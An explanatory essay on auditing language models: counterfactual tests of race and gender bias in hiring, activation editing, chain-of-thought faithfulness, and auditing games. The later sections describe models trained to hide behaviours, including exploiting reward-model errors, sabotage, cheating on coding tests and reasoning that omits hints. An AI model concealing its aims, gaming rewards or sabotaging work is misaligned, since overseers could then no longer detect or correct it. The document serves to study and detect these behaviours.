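Text is easier to edit than an X-ray, so researchers can use a counterfactual test to measure how race affects a language model's decisions. They change one attribute of an input, keep the rest the same and see whether the decision changes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in the candidate's name and pronouns, which signalled race and gender. The models decided whether to interview each candidate, and every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

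The researchers first tested four open models in a simple setting like those of earlier studies and found racial gaps in interview rates of about two percentage points or less. They then added details a real employer might supply, such as Meta's name, its office locations and the description of company culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Averaged over the four warnings, gaps reached about 12 points, and some combinations of model, details and warning produced gaps of up to 15. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

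When the commercial models wrote out their reasoning first, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10 per cent of candidates. The researchers suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page explained the direction of the bias, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted that language. The tests therefore showed that realistic details bring out the bias, but they didn't explain why.

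Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added one line saying the candidate belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. In this test and another for a selective job at General Motors, gaps reached 7.6 points. Since the colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus, the decisions alone don't prove that the models inferred race.

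In the conditions where the commercial models showed a significant bias, neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any written justification that mentioned race or gender. The same was true of Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning on 63 résumés for which changing the name and pronouns had changed the decision. For example, the model recommended interviewing an IT specialist with a military background when the name was Tamika Williams, citing 20 years of experience "despite some format issues", but recommended rejection when the name was Todd Baker, partly because of the outdated format and the lack of experience at a modern technology company.

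Other audits have reached different results, depending on the model and the decision they tested. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles each, with distinctively Black or white names, and asked for a one-word answer on whether to call the candidate. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 points in favour of white names. McNemar's test, which is standard for such data, ignores the pairs in which both candidates got the same answer. With $b$ and $c$ for the other two counts, it computes

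$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(510-1)^2}{1396} \approx 186$$

and any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The 13 later models had either no significant gap or one that favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

That is encouraging, but the prompts were simple. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gao and colleagues measured a racial gap of only 0.4 points, while Karvonen and Marks measured a gap of at least 6 points when the prompt included details about Meta. Simple prompts may therefore miss bias that appears with realistic ones.

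The result can also depend on which decision the auditor tests. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent. Part of this gap came from the researchers' wording, which described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic". When the descriptions were identical, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter. An employer whose model favours women when choosing whom to interview can't assume that it also favours them on pay.

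### Editing race and gender inside the model

Because warnings in the prompt had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the open models' activations. Their method assumes that a model represents race along a direction in its activation space, as TCAV assumes for other concepts. It moves every input's activations to the same neutral point along that direction. They repeat the following steps at each layer.

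They first run the model on short invented scenarios in which the person's race is known and average the activations for each group, which gives $r_+$ and $r_-$. They subtract one average from the other and divide each component by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that components with naturally large values don't dominate. Scaling the result to length 1 gives the direction $u$:

$$d = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma}, \qquad u = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

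The neutral point $b$ is halfway between the positions of the two averages along this direction:

$$b = \tfrac12\,(r_+\cdot u + r_-\cdot u)$$

When the model reads a real résumé, a program shifts each set of activations $v$ along the direction until it reaches that point:

$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose a layer had only two units, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the group averages were (5.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 4.5). The difference is (4, −3), which has length 5, so $u$ is (0.8, −0.6). The averages lie at 3.5 and −1.5 along this direction, and the midpoint is 1. Suppose a résumé produces activations of (4, 2) with a white name and (2.4, 3.2) with a Black name. These lie at 2 and 0 along $u$. The program moves both to the midpoint, the first back by 1 and the second forward by 1, and both become (3.2, 2.6). The later layers receive identical numbers, so they can't treat the two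 candidates differently.

In a real model the two versions also differ in ways that one direction does not capture, so some bias can remain. Karvonen and Marks shifted race and gender in this way at every word and layer. The remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. The table shows how the edit affected the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the share of candidates they accepted in the realistic setting.

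| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit reduced capability only slightly, except in Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can hardly explain all of Gemma-3 12B's 13.5-point rise. If two equally large groups are 15 points apart and both move to a rate between their old ones, the average changes by at most 7.5 points. The edit probably also made the model more lenient towards everybody. An employer would need to check this separately, because a screener can treat groups equally and still select the wrong people.

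A measure of bias can even improve while the bias gets worse. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, examined BBQ, a standard test for stereotypes in language models. Some of its questions don't give enough information to answer, so the correct response is "unknown". The bias score for these questions is

$$\text{score} = \text{share of questions answered} \times (2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. A model can lower its score by answering less often. When the researchers removed a stereotype direction from one model, the share of religion questions it answered fell from 85 to 49 per cent. Working backwards from their figures, $2p-1$ rose from about 0.09 to 0.15, so its answers had become more stereotyped. The score nevertheless fell slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072.

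Editing may also work less well when race is closely tied to the content of the task. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used a sparse autoencoder to split models' activations into parts and found one associated with Black patients. When one model invented case histories about cocaine abuse, it made 88 per cent of the patients Black. A warning in the prompt reduced this to 64 per cent, and switching off that part reduced it to 46 per cent. But when the models had to judge real patients' notes, switching off all the parts related to race changed their preference between "yes" and "no" by less than 3 per cent. A warning in the prompt worked better. It reduced the racial gap in four of five tasks but overcorrected in the fifth.

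These results don't contradict Karvonen and Marks's, because the interventions were different. Karvonen and Marks shifted a direction at every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace changed selected parts at one layer, or at five in a further test. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex cases the representation of race may be spread out and entangled with medical concepts, so removing it could damage the diagnosis. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also warns that erasing a concept does not guarantee fairness, and that erasing too little can give a false sense of protection.

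### Finding unmentioned biases with tests alone

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test for race and gender bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates its own candidate attributes and tests them without access to the model's activations. It searches for attributes that change decisions but rarely appear among the model's stated reasons.

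The program groups a task's inputs by similarity and shows 30 of them to a language model, which suggests attributes that might matter, such as the tone of a loan application. For each attribute, the language model writes instructions for adding it to an input and for removing it. A quality check then rejects attributes whose edits also change something else, and 42 per cent failed this check. Finally, the program drops any attribute that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30 per cent of its ordinary answers.

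Next, the program runs the model on pairs of inputs with and without each remaining attribute and applies McNemar's test. It uses a stricter threshold when it tests more attributes, which limits false alarms. To save money, it starts with a few inputs and stops early if an effect is already clear or is unlikely to become significant. It also checks the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed, and again drops attributes that the model cites too often.

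Arcuschin and colleagues tried this on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and on three tasks: hiring, loan approval and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application indicated that the applicant belonged to a minority religion rather than a majority one, a net difference of about 92 approvals across 2,500 applications. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

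The program also detected the biases that Karvonen and Marks had found by hand. Every gender bias it reported favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. Some of its findings were new. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish by 4.0 points, although the job description did not mention languages. Three models favoured loan applicants with better English by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two of these also favoured applications written in a formal tone.

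Case reports about explanations rarely include a success rate, but Arcuschin and colleagues measured one. They instructed a model to favour or penalise certain attributes and either hide the bias or admit it. The bias-detection program caught 85 per cent of the hidden biases and correctly ignored all the admitted ones. Real biases may be subtler than those created by a prompt, so the rate could be lower in practice.

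If the program reports no bias, it has only failed to find biases that the model leaves unmentioned. It reported none for Grok in university admissions, largely because Grok often discussed applicants' backgrounds openly, and the researchers note that the underlying biases still exist. An auditor who wants to know about every bias would also have to test for the ones the model mentions.

### What a look inside can add

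This program found new factors from decisions alone, which weakens the argument that people need interpretability to discover bias. However, it tests only factors that a language model suggests, and it can't identify the computation behind an effect.

Looking inside a model can suggest further attributes to test. The part that Ahsan and Wallace found responded to the words "Black" and "African American" in hospital notes, but also to mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. This led them to ask whether the models associated Black patients with violence. When they boosted the part, the share of patients the models classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in a small model and 80 in a larger one. Boosting the corresponding parts for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points. None of the models' explanations contained a race-related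 term.

The experiment is good evidence that the association exists, but it exaggerates the association's everyday importance, because the parts related to race had little effect on ordinary clinical decisions. The link between race and crime is also a familiar stereotype that an auditor could have guessed, so a more convincing demonstration would uncover an association nobody had thought of. The names of the parts need checking too. A public database described one part as referring to vehicle maintenance, but in hospital notes it responded to replacement heart valves.

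Activations can also help identify the cause of a bias when decisions alone don't reveal it. Karvonen and Marks derived their race direction from unrelated scenarios, but shifting activations along it sharply reduced the bias between colleges. This suggests that the models treated the colleges as signs of race and weren't responding only to their prestige. The evidence isn't conclusive, because names also correlate with income and education, and the direction may partly reflect those.

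Explanations might even help predict bias. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks found that models in which more race- and gender-related parts influenced decisions in simple tests tended to be more biased in realistic tests. But they tested only a few models and worried that the pattern might be due to chance, so employers can't yet use this method in place of realistic tests.

### Stated reasons as explanations

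A language model's chain of thought would be the most convenient explanation for an auditor if it included everything that affected the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a chain of thought to count as an explanation. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must include all the critical causes, and the reasoning must be sound. If a candidate's name affected a hiring decision, a rationale that discusses the candidate's real experience but omits the name's effect fails the third condition, even if every sentence in it is true.

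Researchers have tested this mostly with hints. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

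Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two models that had such training. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When further training rewarded models for exploiting the hints, the models acknowledged using them less than 2 per cent of the time.

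Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available reasoning models and found higher rates of acknowledgement, from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in Chen's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The results depend heavily on the scoring method, since two automated ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. A single percentage therefore can't describe how honest a model's reasoning is in general.

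How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged one about unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5 per cent of the time. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of final answers. This difference matters to a rejected applicant, who would normally see only the final answer.

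Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful, since any short text must omit most of what a network computes. They took chains of thought that did not mention a hint and replaced the text with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, so the models had been using the text. When they sampled 16 chains of thought per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint was close to 90 per cent for one model and one kind of hint.

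The first result is a good reason not to dismiss chains of thought as mere decoration. The second is less reassuring than it sounds. If each sample independently had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

although a person who reads one explanation would usually see no mention of it. For two other kinds of hint, extra samples hardly helped. And for an auditor who is looking for discrimination, an explanation that leaves out race has failed whether one calls it unfaithful or incomplete.

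Stated reasons are probably more reliable when a model needs them to solve the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases. Karvonen and Marks suspect that stated reasons are so unreliable in résumé screening because the model doesn't need them. It can decide on a candidate without working through any steps, and almost any résumé contains material for a plausible argument either way. But Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even necessary reasoning can omit an influence on the model's decision.

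Activations may reveal an influence that the text omits. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes of a model's activations to predict whether it would use a hint. Before the model had written a word, the probes did as well as another language model that read the complete chain of thought. After the model had finished writing, they did better. But researchers have to train such a probe on examples of the influence they want to detect, so an auditor would first have to suspect that, say, religion affects loan decisions. The auditor could then simply change the applicant's religion and run the model again.

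## Experiments with language models trained to hide a behaviour

An auditor who suspects that religion affects loan decisions can change the applicant's religion and run the model again. With a large language model, it is often hard to know what to suspect. The model accepts almost any text, and its fault may be a habit or an aim that appears only in certain conversations, such as a slant towards one country's foreign policy or undeserved praise for one group of users. Asking the model may not help, because training can teach it to deny the fault. To test whether explanations reveal faults in image classifiers, researchers planted faults in them, and others now do the same with language models.

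In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a worrying behaviour that it does not admit to. Investigators who don't know what the behaviour is then examine the model with whatever tools the experiment allows, and report what they think is wrong. Since the first team knows the answer, it can mark the report right or wrong, which nobody can do after auditing an ordinary model. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, point out that human investigators can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also vary in skill, and experts are scarce. An AI agent, a language model that runs the investigation by itself, can start afresh many times, so researchers can give it a tool in some runs, withhold the tool in others and compare the success rates.

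### A model trained to please its graders

Marks and colleagues proposed the game in 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden aim concerned reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the model again in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and describe how it was trained. In the first stage, the training text included made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly have. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

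To win, an investigator had to discover that the model was exploiting what it had learned about reward models' errors. Noticing chocolate in every recipe was not enough, because that was only one symptom. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams detected the hidden objective. One of the teams' techniques was to inspect which features of a sparse autoencoder were active, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to measure how much each technique contributed.

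Bricken and colleagues' agent played the same game by questioning the model, searching its training data by meaning and using interpretability tools. It won 13 per cent of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. The researchers concluded that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning.

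The two tools may have done much the same thing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agent succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been an indirect way to search the data for incriminating passages. That would be less useful on a real model, where the data that caused a behaviour may be extremely rare, or the behaviour may not come from any particular documents.

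### Fifty-six models and twelve tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, because testing on a single model can't show whether a tool works in general. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and chose 14 behaviours, which include subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, inventing citations about AI safety, and writing programs that return the expected test answers without solving the problem. They trained each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing it. They then gave each version either weaker or stronger training not to admit the behaviour.

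The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the model it was investigating in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. It ended each run by naming ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model in each configuration.

Some tools only queried the model, in unusual ways. The agent could fix the first words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue a plain text outside any conversation. Each also had an automated version, in which a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the results. Another tool supplied the results of Petri, a program that tests models in long simulated conversations. The five tools that used the model's internals were a sparse autoencoder, an activation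 oracle (which describes activations in words), the logit lens (which shows the words that a middle layer's activations already make likely) and two kinds of steering, which push the activations towards honesty or disclosure.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, automated | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, automated | 53.2% |
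| Fixing the first words, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri results | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. Tools that examine the internals helped most with models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. The average hardly changed for models that had learned from conversations, and it fell by three to four percentage points for models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

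Some tools helped with individual models. One model criticised proposals to regulate AI, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle and 15 with each of two automated prompting tools. The autoencoder's active features concerned AI governance, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No tool that examined the model's internals helped there, but when the model had to write users' messages, it wrote some from people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent investigated further.

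Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools separately, by checking whether their output contained evidence of the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason was that the agent underused them. It never tried plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools could also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often and pursued ideas, such as self-preservation, that it otherwise rarely raised. Sometimes the agent had good evidence but drew no conclusion from it. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder's output included a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

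The gap may narrow as agents improve, since Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model. A more lasting limitation is that every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, and an agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The success rates therefore measure how often a tool helps to find a hidden behaviour, but not how often it would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of five models. Three had been trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and two had no such training. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a human researcher used the results to classify all five correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for the other two. The automated tester's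 own summary identified only one of the three saboteurs, because incriminating conversations got lost among thousands of others. Five models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, but the result shows that a purely behavioural audit can work when the sabotage is overt.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

The weak results for sparse autoencoders in AuditBench fit an earlier and broader test. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 datasets. Each probe had to tell from a language model's activations whether a text had some property, for example whether a headline had run on the front page. The ordinary probes used the activations directly. The alternative first split the activations with a sparse autoencoder and kept only the parts whose average activity differed most between the two classes. For part $i$ the difference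 is

$$\left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j\in T_1} Z_{ji}-\frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j\in T_0} Z_{ji}\right|$$

where $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the texts with and without the property and $Z_{ji}$ is the activity of part $i$ on text $j$. A logistic regression then learned from the top 16 or 128 parts.

If those parts are the concepts the model uses, they should help most when data are scarce or messy. To test this, the researchers imagined an engineer who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data, and checked whether adding the sparse autoencoder to the options would improve the final result. With plenty of data, the engineer would have chosen it for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Adding it brought no average gain when there were few examples or the classes were unbalanced. When some labels were wrong, it did no better than logistic regression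 in a direct comparison.

On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, the sparse autoencoder probes often did worse than plain logistic regression. The named features did help explain why one probe, for the phrase "living room", had failed. It had relied partly on a feature for scientific equipment, and keeping only the most relevant feature raised its AUC by 0.024. But the researchers could usually match such insights with simpler methods. Lee and colleagues cite a related problem, where a feature that tracked a model's refusals in chats did not carry over to ordinary web text.

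Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders need no labelled examples, so they could help investigators discover an unknown behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in the hidden-objectives game, using a sparse autoencoder trained only on general text, and found no reliable improvement. The autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the aim behind them.

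### Turning activations into text

A list of active features still needs interpreting. Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built one that answers questions. The researchers run the model under investigation on a prompt and record an activation $v$. They then give the oracle, a further-trained copy of the same model, a question containing a placeholder, and add $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at that position:

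$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added part the same length as $h$, whichever layer it came from. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. It answers questions about a chatbot's instructions, classifies texts and predicts the words before or after the recorded activations.

None of the oracle's training examples came from a model with a planted secret, so such models are a demanding test. One set of models gives hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word only 21 per cent of the time, though the best earlier tool that examines a model's internals named it 4 per cent of the time. On models that follow a concealed instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle also matched or beat the best method that only queries the model. The oracle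 was not trained to express doubt, so it often answers when it has little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of safety tasks in which about half of such oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

A natural language autoencoder needs no question. It consists of two language models, one that writes a description of an activation and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to make the rebuilt activation $\hat h$ as close as possible to the original $h$, and measure success by

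$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the description was no better than guessing the average. Theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8. The training rewards descriptions that carry information, but it doesn't directly reward true or even readable ones.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the hidden-objectives game, agents with this tool and no training data found the aim 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without it they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is the best evidence so far that investigators can read a hidden aim from activations without first finding the data that caused it. However, the describing model began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already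 held traces of the invented documents. The researchers had also widened the marking scheme to credit evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but favours the kind of evidence this tool produces. The tool didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. Agents who could search only the first-stage training text often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the tool gave them no further benefit.

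The descriptions also contain many false statements. Some quote phrases that do not appear in the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that statements repeated across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training in their tests, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased. The two studies used different models, which may explain the disagreement.

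In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) substantially reduced the false statements in the descriptions by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward covers only claims that a judge can check against the text. Claims about the model's reasoning, which are mostly what an investigator wants, can't be checked this way.

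Descriptions of a model's activations can contain information that the model does not report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions have less to add with a stronger model.

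The descriptions seem to be worst at explaining causes. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions showed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and performance stopped improving early in training. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about the hint's effect. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that. In that paper's experiment, a linear probe found the information in the activation, but readers recovered little of it from the descriptions.

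### Planted behaviours and natural ones

An auditing game can show how often a tool finds a behaviour known to be there. Whether the tool would do as well on an ordinary model depends on how closely planted behaviours resemble those that arise on their own. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after training that planted a behaviour. Across 33 models, the differences revealed the subject of the training even on unrelated text. They concluded that these traces are artificially strong, because a developer's normal training pursues many goals at once and would leave weaker, more scattered traces.

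Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method used to train a behaviour into a model affects how easily tools can detect it. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food or a tendency to mention submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. The success of four tools that use a model's internals still varied widely between these models. The most realistic method worked the quirk into the data of the model's normal training, and the resulting models were often among the hardest to read. The main models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. The tools' success also depends on the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical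 models and found that three such tools all helped an agent find racial bias, but steering made bias about age harder to find.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Their program searches for unexpected responses to prompts, mostly from real users, then edits the prompt and samples new responses to find the cause. In 26 of 30 responses, for example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a short piece of code could return. When the program renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

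The researchers then showed an agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved the predictions in tests on two models, with agents from three companies. The tools' outputs often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

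This shows that tools which help in auditing games can fail to help with a closely related question about an ordinary model. It does not prove that natural behaviours are harder to find, because the agent already knew the behaviour and only had to judge a possible cause. An investigator who can run the model can test a possible cause by making the edit, and one such complete investigation cost about one or two dollars.

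## How organisations use explanations in deployed systems

Most organisations that explain their models want to know why a new model does badly on some inputs, or what to tell a customer who complains. Interviews with their staff show which explanations they use and who sees them.

### Explanations for engineers

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most of them struggled to find out why a model performed poorly, and hoped that explanations would help. They also wanted to know whether drift in the incoming data affected the model's most important features, and they needed reasons to give customers and the internal auditors who review models at financial firms.

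The other thirty or so worked at about twenty companies, universities and non-profits, and described explanations already in use. Engineers were by far the most common audience. They checked whether a model's most important features, or the training examples most similar to an input, made sense, usually before the model went live. Of the eight deployments Bhatt and colleagues list, five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None served the borrowers or patients whom the models affected. The usual explanation was a feature attribution, most often Shapley values. Nobody reported using global explanations in a deployed system, although auditors need them to look for bias.

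Organisations had several reasons for not showing explanations to the public. Explanations often differed from what experts expected, partly because the models had learned spurious correlations, so some organisations had an expert check each one first. Some kinds of explanation, such as a list of the most influential training examples, took too long to compute while a customer waited. Telling applicants what would have changed a decision is useful only if a person could make that change, and many tools simply returned the nearest case with a different outcome. Explanations could also leak private information. Many organisations had never decided what they wanted explanations for, and some treated explainability as a formality.

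In the three deployments for loan officers, risk analysts and moderators, organisations judged explanations by completeness (whether the scores add up correctly). Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that passing this test does not show a loan officer whether a higher income would help an applicant. Many organisations also tried to keep explanations close to experts' intuition, which may hide the odd results that reveal faults.

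Most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they probably cared more about explanation than most companies did. The interviews also took place before chatbots were widely used. The interviews are good evidence of what these organisations had adopted and why, but Bhatt and colleagues did not measure whether using explanations improved the engineers' models.

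Two other studies from 2020 examined practitioners more closely. Hong, Hullman and Bertini, in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 of them and found that explanations often helped colleagues in different roles compare their understanding of a model and build trust in one another. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two tools, SHAP and a readable model like the one Caruana's team built for pneumonia. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed, which may lead engineers to miss the faults the charts were supposed to reveal.

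### Two explanations of the same alert

Hospital staff may have only minutes to use an explanation. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's condition will set off the hospital's early-warning alarm.

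The participants saw two cases in which the alert was correct and two post-hoc methods each listed three main factors behind it. For the first patient, one method gave the top rank to the vital sign that set off the alarm, while the other did not list it. For the second patient, both methods listed the vital sign but ranked it differently.

The disagreement did not greatly concern the participants, as long as the alerts were accurate. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and consider it alongside everything else they knew. Three pointed out that conflicting explanations can lead to the same decision, and one of them said different evidence often supports the same conclusion in medicine. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because staff would then have to find out what was wrong. The participants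 worried more about false alarms, which would make them stop paying attention.

This attitude is sensible when an alert only has to bring somebody to the bedside, because examining the patient is a better check than comparing two lists of factors. It would be harder to defend if the explanation guided treatment. One doctor would trust such a tool to prioritise patients but not to choose a drug or a dose.

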